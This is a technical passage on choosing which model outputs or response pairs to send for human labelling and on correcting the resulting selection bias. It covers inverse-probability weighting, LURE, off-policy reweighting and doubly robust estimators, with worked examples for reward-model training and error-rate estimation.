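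The difference in the number of labels needed can be large. Suppose there are 100 pairs, a label on one doesn't help with another, and the true gap is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. A rule based on the margin alone keeps requesting labels across all 100 pairs until the sign of the smallest gap is clear. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ labels. Zhao and Jun's rule stops requesting labels for a pair once the sign of its gap is clear, and needs about $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$.

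They prove that, with high probability, a more elaborate algorithm identifies the preferred response in every pair, and they give a bound on the number of labels that depends on how difficult the particular pairs are. The proof assumes that a linear score on known features describes people's preferences exactly. It also uses a confidence bound that does not hold when earlier answers influence later requests, so the algorithm ends by collecting fresh labels for every pair it selected.

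On human comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, the simpler rule led to better predictions of held-out preferences than five alternatives, including random selection. Requesting the closest calls did worse at first but ended up about level with it. But in a simulation with 60 easy and 40 hard pairs, requesting the closest calls did far worse than every other method. The responses in the hard pairs all differed in much the same way, so labels on those pairs gave little information about whatever distinguished the responses in the easy ones.

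A prediction near 50:50 can mean that people are divided or that the reward models disagree. Suppose ten reward models all give a response a 50% chance of winning. They all predict that people are divided, so another label would add little. If five models give it 90% and the other five 10%, the average is still 50%, but some of the models must be wrong, and a label would help show which. A measure called BALD distinguishes these cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. It is 0 bits in the first case and 0.53 bits in the second.

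*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that BALD alone did not beat random selection in its main test, which used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The pairs with the highest scores resembled one another, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Adding a second term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen removed the repetition. The combined rule needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were absent from the training data. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same when the underlying model had 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

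*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses one formula to select for both variety and uncertainty. It represents each response by the features in the reward model's last layer. The information a pair's label adds about the model is proportional to the squared distance between the two responses times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other. A pair with $p=0.9$ adds 1.44 times as much information as a pair with $p=0.5$ if its responses are twice as far apart. The selection rule, known as D-optimal design, chooses a batch whose combined information covers as many directions in feature space as possible.

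Shen and colleagues tested eight rules on three language models, with reward models in place of human labellers. D-optimal design gave better and more stable results than the others, including one that requested labels for the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50:50.

### Baselines, labellers and noise

Random selection is a stronger baseline in some experiments than in others. Oh and colleagues drew pairs from the current model's own new responses, which they suggest are already informative enough to leave little room for improving on random selection. Melo and colleagues used a pool of about 93,000 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so random selection often repeated prompts. A random rule that avoids repeated prompts might achieve part of their saving, although they found that both terms of their rule mattered.

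The experiments also differ in the source of their labels. Two studies, one by Melo and colleagues and one by Zhao and Jun, used human labels and found gains. Both trained only a small component on top of a fixed language model, and neither used the resulting reward model to train a language model. Melikidze and colleagues saw selection by uncertainty fail most clearly at that step. The other experiments used models as labellers, which may be more consistent than people. According to Melo and colleagues, people agree on such comparisons only 60–75% of the time.

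Simulations suggest that the best request rule can depend on how noisy the labels are. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, ranked a fixed set of items by comparing them in pairs. Requesting the least certain pair recovered the ranking best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise level, a rule that aimed to separate the items' estimated strengths did better. The items had no text or features, so the result is only weak evidence about reward models.

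For a reward model trained on human labels, the evidence best supports a request rule that combines uncertainty with variety. It gives little support to uncertainty alone. A moderation system has a separate reason to request labels on uncertain outputs, because the reviewer's verdict also decides what happens to the post. None of these experiments measured that benefit.

### What a threshold leaves out

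Under a threshold rule, people would label all 200 unsure outputs in the example pool and none of the 800 confident ones. The labels for the confident outputs are then missing at random (MAR), and the collected labels are enough to answer any question about the unsure group, where people find 80 violations.

These labels cannot be used to answer questions about the whole pool, because the rule violates positivity. Weighting uses labelled outputs to stand in for similar unlabelled ones, and the confident group has no labelled outputs. The 800 outputs in that group could contain anywhere from 0 to 800 violations, so the labels are compatible with any overall rate from 8% to 88%. Applying the same threshold to a million outputs would still leave the confident group unlabelled. Retraining the judge does not help much either, because its confident mistakes never enter its training data.

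A reward model's scores can also lack support in the labels, as in the earlier example where nobody compared the good responses with the bad ones. Suppose responses differ only in length and politeness, and the two responses in every labelled pair are equally polite. Two otherwise identical reward models, one that adds a point for politeness and one that subtracts a point, make the same predictions for all the labelled pairs and opposite predictions for any pair that differs only in politeness. Zhao and Jun prove a general version for linear reward models. If the labelled pairs leave some direction in feature space uncovered, different parameters can reverse a preference elsewhere without changing the probability of any observed label.

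A threshold is therefore safe when the developer cares only about outputs above it, or has good reason to trust the model's form to generalize from those outputs to the unlabeled ones below it.

### Filling the gap with the model's own labels

Ji and colleagues used the model's own guesses as labels in training. A developer who does the same to measure a rate assumes that the model is right about every output it is confident about. A judge that marks all 800 confident outputs as harmless would put the violation rate at 8%, when the true rate is 12%. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts requires only that they be right on average. If the judge gives the confident outputs an average violation probability of 5%, the estimate is correct, at $(80 + 0.05 \times 800)/1{,}000 = 12\%$. If the average is 1%, the estimate is 8.8%. Either way, a developer who uses a threshold has no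 labels from the confident group to check the judge against.

Training on the model's guesses makes it more confident but adds no new information about what people prefer. At Ji and colleagues' threshold of 1.5 points, the model gives the higher-scored response an 82% chance of being preferred. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score gap is the predicted probability minus the label. If the label is 1, the slope is $0.82 - 1 = -0.18$, so training widens the gap, even though 18% of such labels are wrong by the model's own estimate. If the developer uses 0.82 as the label, the slope is zero and the pair has no effect on the model.

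Ji and colleagues' benchmark results show that this extra confidence need not do visible harm, but their theory does not cover it. They prove that the number of requests grows at most as $d^2/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best response and any worse one. The proof assumes a linear reward and a version of the algorithm that leaves the model unchanged when it skips a request.

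Filling in missing labels with guesses is easier to defend when people also label a small random sample of the confident outputs, because the developer can then measure how often the guesses are wrong.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The most direct way to get those few labels is to add a small uniform draw to whatever rule the developer prefers. If the preferred rule requests an output with probability $s(U)$ and the uniform draw independently requests it with probability $f$, the combined request probability is

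$$\pi(X,U) = f + (1-f)\,s(U).$$

The request probability cannot fall below the floor $f$. With $f=0.05$, $s=0$ for confident outputs and $s\approx 0.79$ for unsure ones, the rule gives the example pool's probabilities of 0.05 and 0.8.

With a fixed budget, a higher floor leaves fewer labels for the unsure group. The next table shows this tradeoff for the example pool with an average of 200 labels.

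| Floor | Labels from the confident group | Request probability for unsure outputs | Outputs each confident label stands for | Chance of finding no confident violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 100% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.96 | 100 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 40 | 0.8 | 20 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 160 | 0.2 | 5 | under 0.1% |

A floor of 0.01 satisfies positivity, but two times out of three the developer would find none of the 40 violations in the confident group, and any violation it did find would count as 100. The last row shows plain random selection. A reasonable way to set the floor is to decide how many labels the confident group needs and divide that number by the group's size.

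A second method is softmax sampling. To pick one output from a batch, the system gives output $i$ the probability

$$\frac{e^{U_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the score matters. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and 87%, 12% and 2% at 0.5. Melo and colleagues compared their rule with softmax sampling and two similar methods, one using ranks and one using powers of the score, and theirs learned from fewer labels than any of them.

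All of these methods still need a floor. Under softmax at a temperature of 1, an output whose score is 10 points below another's is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked. If the probability is proportional to a power of the score, an output with a score of zero is never picked. Request probabilities that follow a noisy score also make later estimates of error rates less precise.

Drawing several outputs from one batch makes the probabilities harder to compute. If the system draws two of the three outputs above without replacement at a temperature of 1, their chances of selection are 95%, 76% and 30%. Doubling the single-draw probabilities doesn't work, because it would give the first output a 133% chance. Developers can avoid the problem by making an independent draw for each output, but the number of requests will then vary. In the example pool, it would average 200, with a standard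 deviation of about 8.

If reviewers need a batch of fixed size, the system can reserve some places for random picks. Suppose they can label 10 of 100 outputs. The system sends the 9 with the highest scores and picks the tenth at random from the other 91. The request probability is then exactly 1 for each of the top 9 and 1/91 for each of the rest.

The same approach works for rules that seek variety or large gaps. Shen and colleagues compute a weight for each pair and note that a system can sample pairs in proportion to these weights when all are positive. The DRTS rule of Melikidze and colleagues already includes random sampling, so a developer can estimate a pair's probability of being chosen by repeating the draw many times with the same model. DeltaUCB always takes the pair with the largest plausible gap, so it needs a separate share of pairs chosen at random.

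Comparisons need more care than single outputs because there are many more of them. Thirty responses to a prompt form 435 pairs. If the system requests a label for one pair per prompt and chooses that pair uniformly at random a tenth of the time, a pair that the main rule would never choose has a 0.00023 probability of being selected, and its label would be weighted to represent about 4,350 pairs. A developer who mainly cares about one language model's responses can draw the random pairs from those responses alone, which leaves far fewer pairs to cover.

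Random picks can also help meet the conditions of a convergence proof. Jayasinghe and colleagues' proof covers rules that adapt to earlier answers, and they meet its conditions by sometimes choosing a pair at random instead of using the scores.

### What to record at the time of the request

When the rule uses chance, each entry in the log described earlier needs these fields:

- as before, the score, the model version, the batch, the request probability and whether a label came back
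- the output's identifier and the time
- the version of the rule and its settings, such as the floor and the temperature
- the random number that decided the request, and whether the system requested a label
- who or what supplied the label: a person, a judge or the model's own guess

The system has to record the score, the probability and the random number when it decides whether to request a label, because the model may change soon afterwards. Shen and colleagues got better results from their rules with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. At their smallest batch size of 125, a dataset of 10,000 labels would contain requests from about 80 versions of the model.

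Logging the random number along with the request probability lets someone check that the rule operated as written. With independent draws, the system should have requested a label exactly when the number was below the probability. If an output with a probability of 0.05 and a random number of 0.62 has a human label, someone probably added the label by hand, perhaps because the output looked bad. The logged probability is then wrong for that output, and the developer should keep its label separate from the others.

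The probabilities can also be used to check the total number of requests. The system should have requested labels for about 40 of the 800 confident outputs in the example pool, give or take 12. If the log contains 70 requests for these outputs, either the code or the record is wrong.

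## Weighting requested labels in reward-model training

A developer who has logged the request probabilities can use them to undo the request rule's effect on training. This matters mainly when the reward model is misspecified, because the rule then influences which errors the model makes. The correction adds only one multiplication to the training code, but it makes the fit noisier, and it is unclear whether it improves large neural networks.

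### Dividing by the request probability

For each labelled comparison $i$, the training code computes the Bradley-Terry loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ as usual and multiplies it by one over the logged request probability $\pi_i$. For a pool of $N$ comparisons, the weighted loss is

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

Comparisons without a label have $R_i=0$ and drop out. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

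The weighting works because each comparison contributes its own loss on average over the random draw that decides whether to request its label. With probability $\pi_i$ it adds $\ell_i/\pi_i$ to the sum, and otherwise it adds nothing, so its expected contribution is $\pi_i \times \ell_i/\pi_i = \ell_i$. This holds for every comparison and every $\theta$, so the expected weighted loss equals the loss the developer would have computed if people had labelled the whole pool. This result requires both MAR and positivity. If people ignore some requests, $\pi_i$ has to be the probability that a label arrives, and the developer must estimate how likely people are to respond.

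In the example pool, the weights are 1/0.05 = 20 for the confident group and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the unsure group. A judge that gives every output the same probability learns a violation rate of 33% from the raw labels, but with the weighted labels it learns the correct rate, $(2\times 20 + 64\times 1.25)/1{,}000 = 12\%$.

Weights also help in the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, where a request rule produced 5, 5 and 50 labels for three pairs and training made the best response the least likely. The request probabilities were 0.1, 0.1 and 1, so the weights are 10, 10 and 1, which makes every weighted count 50. With plenty of labels in these proportions, weighting moves the fitted $\theta$ from 0.40 to −0.43, and the best response ranks first again. With only 60 labels, the weighted fit still has the wrong sign by chance in about 8% of runs, compared with about 97% for the unweighted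 fit.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved a general guarantee for this procedure. The learner chooses from a finite set of candidate models, none of which has to be right, and the request probabilities may depend on all earlier labels. If no request probability falls below a floor $p_{\min}$, the weighted loss converges to the true loss for every candidate at once, so the learner ends up with the best model in the set. In the worst case it may need $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as a learner with a random sample. This bound can be loose. With a floor of 0.05, the factor is 800.

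Their own request rule does much better. It keeps a list of models that still fit the labels reasonably well and sets each output's request probability to the largest difference in loss between any two of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. An output gets a request probability of 0.05 only if the remaining models' losses on it differ by at most 0.05, so its weight of 20 multiplies a small difference. Under this rule, the guarantee holds without a minimum request probability. A rule based on a single model's confidence lacks this protection, because that model can be confident about an output on which other plausible models would disagree.

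### Effective sample size and clipping

In the example pool, the 40 labels from the confident group make up a fifth of the labels but carry four-fifths of the total weight. The weighted result therefore depends heavily on a few people's answers. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{40\times 20^2 + 160\times 1.25^2} \approx 62.$$

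If all labels were equally noisy, a weighted average of these 200 would be about as precise as a plain average of 62. The formula is a rough guide because noise usually varies. Here, nearly all the heavily weighted labels record harmless outputs, so they vary little, and the 200 labels give about as precise an estimate of the overall violation rate as 115 random ones would. If a model can tell the groups apart, the 160 labels from the unsure group remain as informative about that group as they were before weighting.

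Clipping limits the effect of very large weights by replacing every weight above a cap with the cap. This makes the fit steadier but brings back part of the bias. The table shows the violation rate that the one-number judge would learn, calculated as the weighted total of violations divided by the sum of the weights.

| Largest weight allowed | Learned violation rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
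| 20 (no clipping) | 12% | 62 |
| 10 | 17% | 85 |
| 5 | 22.5% | 128 |
| 1.25 (equal weights) | 33% | 200 |

A related method, flattening, raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, confident labels count 4 times as much as unsure ones, down from 16 times. In this pool, a cap of 5 has the same effect.

Clipping makes the most sense when only a few weights are extremely large. In the earlier example with thirty responses to a prompt, one randomly chosen pair stood for about 4,350 others and would dominate any training batch that contained it. If much of the dataset needs clipping, the request rule's floor was too low, and collecting more labels on the outputs it rarely selected would help more than choosing a better cap.

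Dividing all the weights by their average over the dataset, which is 5 here, turns them into 4 and 0.25. This keeps the loss on its usual scale, so the developer can keep the same learning rate. Training code usually processes labels in small batches. Rescaling the weights within each batch would undo part of the correction, because a batch that happened to contain only uncertain outputs would count as much as one containing both kinds.

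Weighting cannot add detail about regions where few labels were collected. Van Tulder and Loog (2022) point out in *On the reusability of samples in active learning* that a weighted sample can have the right balance on average while still describing the neglected regions coarsely. In the example pool, the confident group still has only 40 labels after weighting. This is a problem when a developer uses labels requested by one model to train another, because the second model may need more detail in those regions. Van Tulder and Loog argue that no active request rule can produce labels that suit every later model, because every such rule must undersample something.

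Van Tulder and Loog also built a dataset on which weighting did harm. It had two dense clusters surrounded by a ring of outliers with the opposite labels. A classifier that draws curved boundaries did consistently worse with weighted requested labels than with random ones, and in many runs a single heavily weighted outlier had skewed it. But the effect was hard to produce on purpose because the density of the ring had to be just right, and two linear classifiers did not show the problem on the same data.

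### Drawing from a pool without replacement

Dividing by $\pi_i$ is simplest when the system makes a separate draw for each output. Many systems instead pick outputs one at a time from a fixed pool, without replacement. An output's overall chance of selection is then awkward to compute, as in the earlier softmax example, but the probability of each draw is available. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights that need only those probabilities.

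Let $N$ be the number of outputs in the pool, $M$ the number of labels, $q_m$ the probability of picking the output chosen at draw $m$, and $\ell_m$ that output's loss. Weighting each loss by $1/(Nq_m)$ and averaging over the $M$ labels gives the wrong answer. Suppose a pool has two outputs with losses of 1 and 0, so the average loss is 0.5, and people label both. If the system picks the output with loss 1 first, with probability 0.8, it then picks the other with probability 1. The weights are $1/(2\times 0.8)=0.625$ and $1/(2\times 1)=0.5$, and the estimate is $(0.625\times 1+0.5\times 0)/2\approx 0.31$. The second draw could reach only the remaining output, so it carries no information about the one already taken.

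The remedy is to add the known losses back in at every draw:

$$a_m = \frac{\ell_m}{N q_m} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t<m}\ell_t.$$

The first term estimates what the remaining outputs contribute to the pool's average loss, and the second is the exact contribution of the outputs already drawn. Each $a_m$ therefore equals the pool's average loss in expectation. Their average does too, but it gives more weight to early draws. If the system draws 200 outputs uniformly from 1,000, the first gets a weight of 1.20 and the last 0.80, though they differ only in their order.

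The "levelled unbiased risk estimator", or LURE, removes this imbalance. It multiplies each $a_m$ by a constant $c_m$ before averaging, and chooses the constants so that the expected weight on every draw is 1. The loss $\ell_m$ appears in $a_m$ and in every later term, so its total weight is

$$v_m = \frac{c_m}{N q_m} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=m+1}^{M} c_t.$$

Before draw $m$ there are $N-m+1$ outputs left, and the expected value of $1/q_m$ is exactly that number. An expected weight of 1 therefore requires

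$$(N-m+1)\,c_m + \sum_{t=m+1}^{M} c_t = N.$$

Subtracting the same equation for draw $m+1$ leaves $(N-m+1)\,c_m = (N-m-1)\,c_{m+1}$. At the last draw, $c_M = N/(N-M+1)$. Working backwards from there gives

$$c_m = \frac{N(N-M)}{(N-m)(N-m+1)},$$

and substituting this into $v_m$ gives the LURE weight. If $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability that a uniform draw would have picked the same output, the weight is

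$$v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

The training loss is the average of $v_m\ell_m$ over the $M$ labels.

The bracket compares the uniform probability with the actual one. For the first of 200 draws from a pool of 1,000, a uniform draw has probability 0.001 and gives a weight of 1. An output with a draw probability of 0.0002 gets

$$1 + \left(\frac{0.001}{0.0002} - 1\right)\frac{800}{999} \approx 4.2,$$

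and one with a probability of 0.004 gets about 0.4. The fraction after the bracket pulls the weights towards 1 as people label more of the pool. If they label all of it, every weight is 1.

In a single run, the weights need not average 1. In the softmax example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a system that draws the top two outputs in order gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.68. Runs that pick the third output offset these low weights by giving it a much larger one. LURE also needs positivity at every draw. If the rule never picks certain outputs, the estimated loss falls short by their contribution to the pool's average.

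Weighting can sometimes reduce noise rather than add it. If the system could draw outputs with probability proportional to their loss, the first draw's weighted loss, $\ell_1/(Nq_1)$, would equal the pool's average loss whichever output it picked, because $\ell_1$ cancels. This requires already having the labels, but a rule that finds high-loss outputs reasonably well can still make the weighted estimate less variable than the unweighted one. For training, the ideal probabilities are proportional to the size of each output's gradient, meaning how much the output would change the parameters.

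### Effects on trained models

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether a better estimate of the loss leads to a better model. In their first experiment, they fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, a misspecified model that weighting should improve in theory. They were more likely to request labels for points far from those already chosen. Across 1,000 runs, weighting brought the line close to the one they would have got from labelling all 101 points, even with few labels.

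They then trained Bayesian neural networks with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. To make the data difficult, they gave a tenth of the training images random labels and kept 100 times as many zeros as nines. The weights removed the bias in the estimated loss without making it more variable, but networks trained with the weights had slightly higher test loss and slightly lower accuracy than networks trained without them. Weighting made little difference or did slight harm on balanced digits, on images of clothing and with a different type of Bayesian network.

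Their explanation was that two errors partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low (overfitting). An active request rule picks hard examples, which makes the training loss too high (selection bias). Weighting removes only the second error. When they measured both, overfitting was much smaller than selection bias for the straight line, but for the digit networks the two were similar in size and opposite in sign.

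These results were consistent with doubts about importance weighting in deep learning that Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton raised in 2019. Importance weights determine how a model trades errors on some examples against errors on others, so they should matter less in a deep network that fits every training label and has no such errors to trade.

A follow-up the same year cast doubt on the cancellation account. In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) used networks that tend to fit simple functions at first and more complex ones as labels arrive. These networks overfit less than the comparison networks. If overfitting had been hiding the benefit of weighting, that benefit should have appeared here, at least on the datasets where selection bias was the larger error. But training with LURE weights left the test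 loss essentially unchanged across nine small regression datasets, with 40 repetitions on each.

They proposed a different explanation. A model's expected error on new data is its squared bias plus its variance, which measures how much the fitted model changes from one training set to another. Overfitting shows up as variance, which always adds to the error and so cannot cancel a bias. They suggested that weighting reduces the bias but raises the variance by a similar amount, and that an inflexible model still gains because a few labels are enough to fit it, which keeps the extra variance small. They did not test this hypothesis separately, but it is consistent with both sets of results.

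Neither study involved a language model. A reward model has billions of parameters, which suggests that weighting the labels would have little effect. But people often disagree about the same comparison, so a reward model can fit every label only by memorising noise. If training stops before that point, the model still fits some labels better than others, and weighting can change which ones. The effect of weighting may therefore depend on how long the model is trained as well as on its size.

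### Which population the weights restore

Weighting labels by the inverse of their request probabilities makes them represent the pool to which the developer applied the request rule. That pool is the right target for a judge that will keep screening the same kind of traffic. But the responses a reward model scores during later training soon stop resembling those that people compared, so a misspecified reward model fitted to the original pool may be wrong about them.

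Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the target accordingly. They call the language model a policy. Suppose an old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote both responses in a labelled pair, $a_1$ and $a_2$, for the prompt $s$, and the developer wants the reward model to suit the current policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$. The weight is

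$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_1\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a_2\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_1\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_2\mid s)}.$$

The probabilities of the prompt and the human label would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are probabilities of writing a response, not of requesting a label.

For example, suppose the old policy included a worked example in 20% of its answers, the new one does so in 60%, and they otherwise write alike. A response's weight is then multiplied by 3 if it has a worked example and by 0.5 if it doesn't.

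| Worked examples in the pair | Share under old policy | Share under new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses | 4% | 36% | 9 |
| One response | 32% | 48% | 1.5 |
| Neither | 64% | 16% | 0.25 |

The weights turn the old shares into the new ones, but 1,000 weighted labels then give only as much precision as 250 equally weighted ones. This loss grows quickly as the policies become more different. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a largest weight of 10 can require 100 times as many labels as a largest weight of 1 for the same bound.

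If an uncertainty-based rule also decided which pairs people labelled, the developer has to correct for both steps by dividing each pair's policy ratio by its request probability. Without this division, the weighted data would reflect the new policy's mix of responses but over-represent the pairs that the rule was more likely to select.

Weighting cannot correct for the absence of responses that the old policy practically never wrote. Language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so positivity holds formally. But a response that the old policy would write once in a billion attempts will not be in the dataset. If the new policy has learned a new behavior, such as flattering the user in a way the old one never did, the developer needs labels on the new policy's outputs.

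The choice of target also depends on which errors the developer most wants to avoid. Weighting labels towards the current policy helps the reward model rank the answers the policy now produces, but makes it less accurate on answers the policy no longer produces. This weighting may be unwise if later training could bring those answers back.

### Tests of reweighting towards the current policy

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used the Skywork reward model instead of people to label the better response in about 278,000 pairs. They trained a smaller reward model on these labels, then trained a language model against it. In most experiments they paused after every 100,000 training samples, reweighted the same pairs, retrained the reward model on them, and continued. The table shows how often Skywork rated the final model's answers, after two such pauses, above the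 dataset's reference answers.

| Task | Language model | Standard training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs and the others are single runs. The gains on chat are small. In another summarisation test, with GPT-4.1 nano replacing Skywork as both labeller and final judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

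It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the weights, because the method also changes the penalty that keeps the language model from drifting. Standard training measures drift from the starting model, while the new method measures it from the model at the latest pause. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time, standard training with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The new penalty alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The comparison did not test retraining the reward model with equal weights, so even the remaining four points may not be due to the weights.

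The weights were also almost equal. To limit their variability, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001. A pair that had become a million times less likely under the new policy still counted about 98.6% as much as a pair whose probability had not changed. Powers up to 0.03 also beat standard training, with win rates of 70–74% compared with 64%, but higher powers showed no sign of working better.

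Their clearest evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. With the full weights, the retrained reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward after three rounds, while standard training stalled. This result agrees with the straight-line experiment, because such a small reward model is badly misspecified on a bumpy reward surface.

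### Combining predicted labels with human corrections

The weighted loss ignores every comparison without a human label. A developer who has a judge can use its guesses for those comparisons and use the human labels to correct them. If $\hat Y_i$ is the judge's guess for comparison $i$, the debiased loss is

$$L_d(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell(\theta;\hat Y_i)+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\Big(\ell(\theta;Y_i)-\ell(\theta;\hat Y_i)\Big)\right].$$

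The first term is the loss on the judge's guess. The second is the change in loss when the human label replaces the guess, multiplied by the usual weight. In expectation the guesses cancel, leaving the loss on human labels for the whole pool, however bad the judge is. When the judge is good, few guesses need correcting and the result is less noisy. The augmented estimator for error rates has the same structure.

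In the Bradley-Terry model, the loss for a score gap $\Delta$ and a label $Y$ is $\log(1+e^{\Delta})-Y\Delta$. The label appears only in the last term, so the debiased loss is ordinary training with an adjusted label,

$$\tilde Y_i=\hat Y_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-\hat Y_i).$$

Suppose the judge marks all 800 outputs in the example pool's confident group as harmless. People label 40 of them and find two violations. Each violation gets an adjusted label of $0+20\times 1=20$, and the other 798 outputs keep a label of 0. The average is 40/800, or 5%, which is correct.

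An adjusted label of 20 lies outside the range of predicted probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The slope of the loss on that example is $\sigma(\Delta)-20$, which is always negative, so the example pushes the score up without limit. In a model that treats similar outputs alike, the unlabelled outputs push the score back down. But a network flexible enough to single out the labelled example can lower its loss indefinitely by raising that example's score. Clipping the weights or stopping training early limits this, and a higher minimum request probability makes it less likely.

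*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) develops a loss of this kind for DPO. It takes the loss on AI labels and subtracts a weighted average of the AI-label loss minus the human-label loss on the pairs that people judged. The weights are again policy ratios, for cases where the human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs came from different language models.

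According to their theory, the error from having few human labels grows with the square root of $\nu/n$, where $\nu$ is how often the AI and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Cutting disagreement from 40% to 10% would therefore reduce the number of human labels needed for the same error by three-quarters. Errors in the weights add another term, which is zero when the weights are known. This is a reason to write the request rule in code and log its probabilities.

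In one test, Xia and colleagues trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Labels from GPT-4o-mini stood in for human ones. The researchers created AI labels by flipping 40% of these at random, and kept the true labels for a random 20% of pairs. Ordinary DPO on the mixture produced a more positive review than the starting model 83.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the debiased method and 96.1% for DPO with all the true labels. The debiased method closed about three-quarters of the gap between the other two.

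The test was mild. Random flips weaken every preference but never reverse it. If people prefer a response 90% of the time, the flipped labels favour it 58% of the time. A real judge biased toward long answers would sometimes reverse the preference. The true labels also covered a random fifth of the same pairs, so the weights had no uneven selection to correct. The results don't include a model trained on the true labels alone, so it is unclear how much the AI labels contributed.

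In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid the Bradley-Terry model and instead estimate how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to the old policy's. They start from a preference model's prediction, then add a correction for each labelled pair. The correction is the human label minus the predicted probability, weighted by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to write each response. The method is called "doubly robust" because the estimate converges to the right value if either the preference model or the assumed old policy is correct. They train the language model to raise this estimate, clipping extreme weights. Xia and colleagues propose a similar method that takes its predictions from an AI judge.

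The same protection is available for labels requested on uncertain outputs. If the developer knows the request probabilities, the weights are correct by design, and errors in the preference model don't bias the estimate. If the developer has to model how often people answer the requests, either that model or the preference model must be right.

### Checking whether weights help

None of these experiments divided a language-model reward model's loss by request probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues and Murray and colleagues used draw probabilities, but they trained small networks or fitted straight lines. Ackermann and colleagues and Xia and colleagues trained language models, but their weights depended on which policy wrote the responses. A developer deciding whether to divide by request probabilities therefore has to rely on theory or test it.

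Once the labels exist, testing whether weighting helps takes little extra work. The developer trains one reward model with weights, one without, and perhaps a third with clipped weights, then compares their accuracy on held-out labelled pairs. These pairs should be a random sample of the target population. If the request rule selected them, the developer has to weight them too, since an unweighted test set would bias the comparison toward the unweighted model.

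If the two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs, the test needs about 1,000 random comparisons for a difference of 2 percentage points in accuracy to be twice its standard error. The uniform part of the request rule in the example pool, with its floor of 0.05, would supply only about 50. With so few, the developer can detect a large failure in the neglected group, such as a judge that misses most of the group's violations, but cannot choose between two reward models of similar quality.

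## Estimating error rates from requested labels

A judge can learn from requested labels without correction if it can represent the true relation between outputs and labels. Estimating an error rate from those labels still requires a correction, because the rate is an average over the whole pool and the labels over-represent the hard outputs. In the example pool of 1,000 outputs, dividing the number of violations found at each request probability by that probability gives 2/0.05 + 64/0.8 = 120 violations. This matches the true rate of 12%, compared with 33% in the raw labels.

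This estimate is right on average, but the result of a single run can be far off. One more violation among the 40 confident labels would raise the estimated count by 20 and the estimated rate by 2 percentage points. Most of the remaining work in estimating error rates is reducing this noise and reporting it honestly.

### When a judge's flags decide what people check

Suppose a different pool of 1,000 outputs contains 100 violations. A judge flags 120 outputs, and 60 of those are violations. People check every flagged output and a random 5% of the rest.

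| Group | Outputs | Violations | Checked | Violations found | Harmless outputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 880 | 40 | 44 | 2 | 42 |

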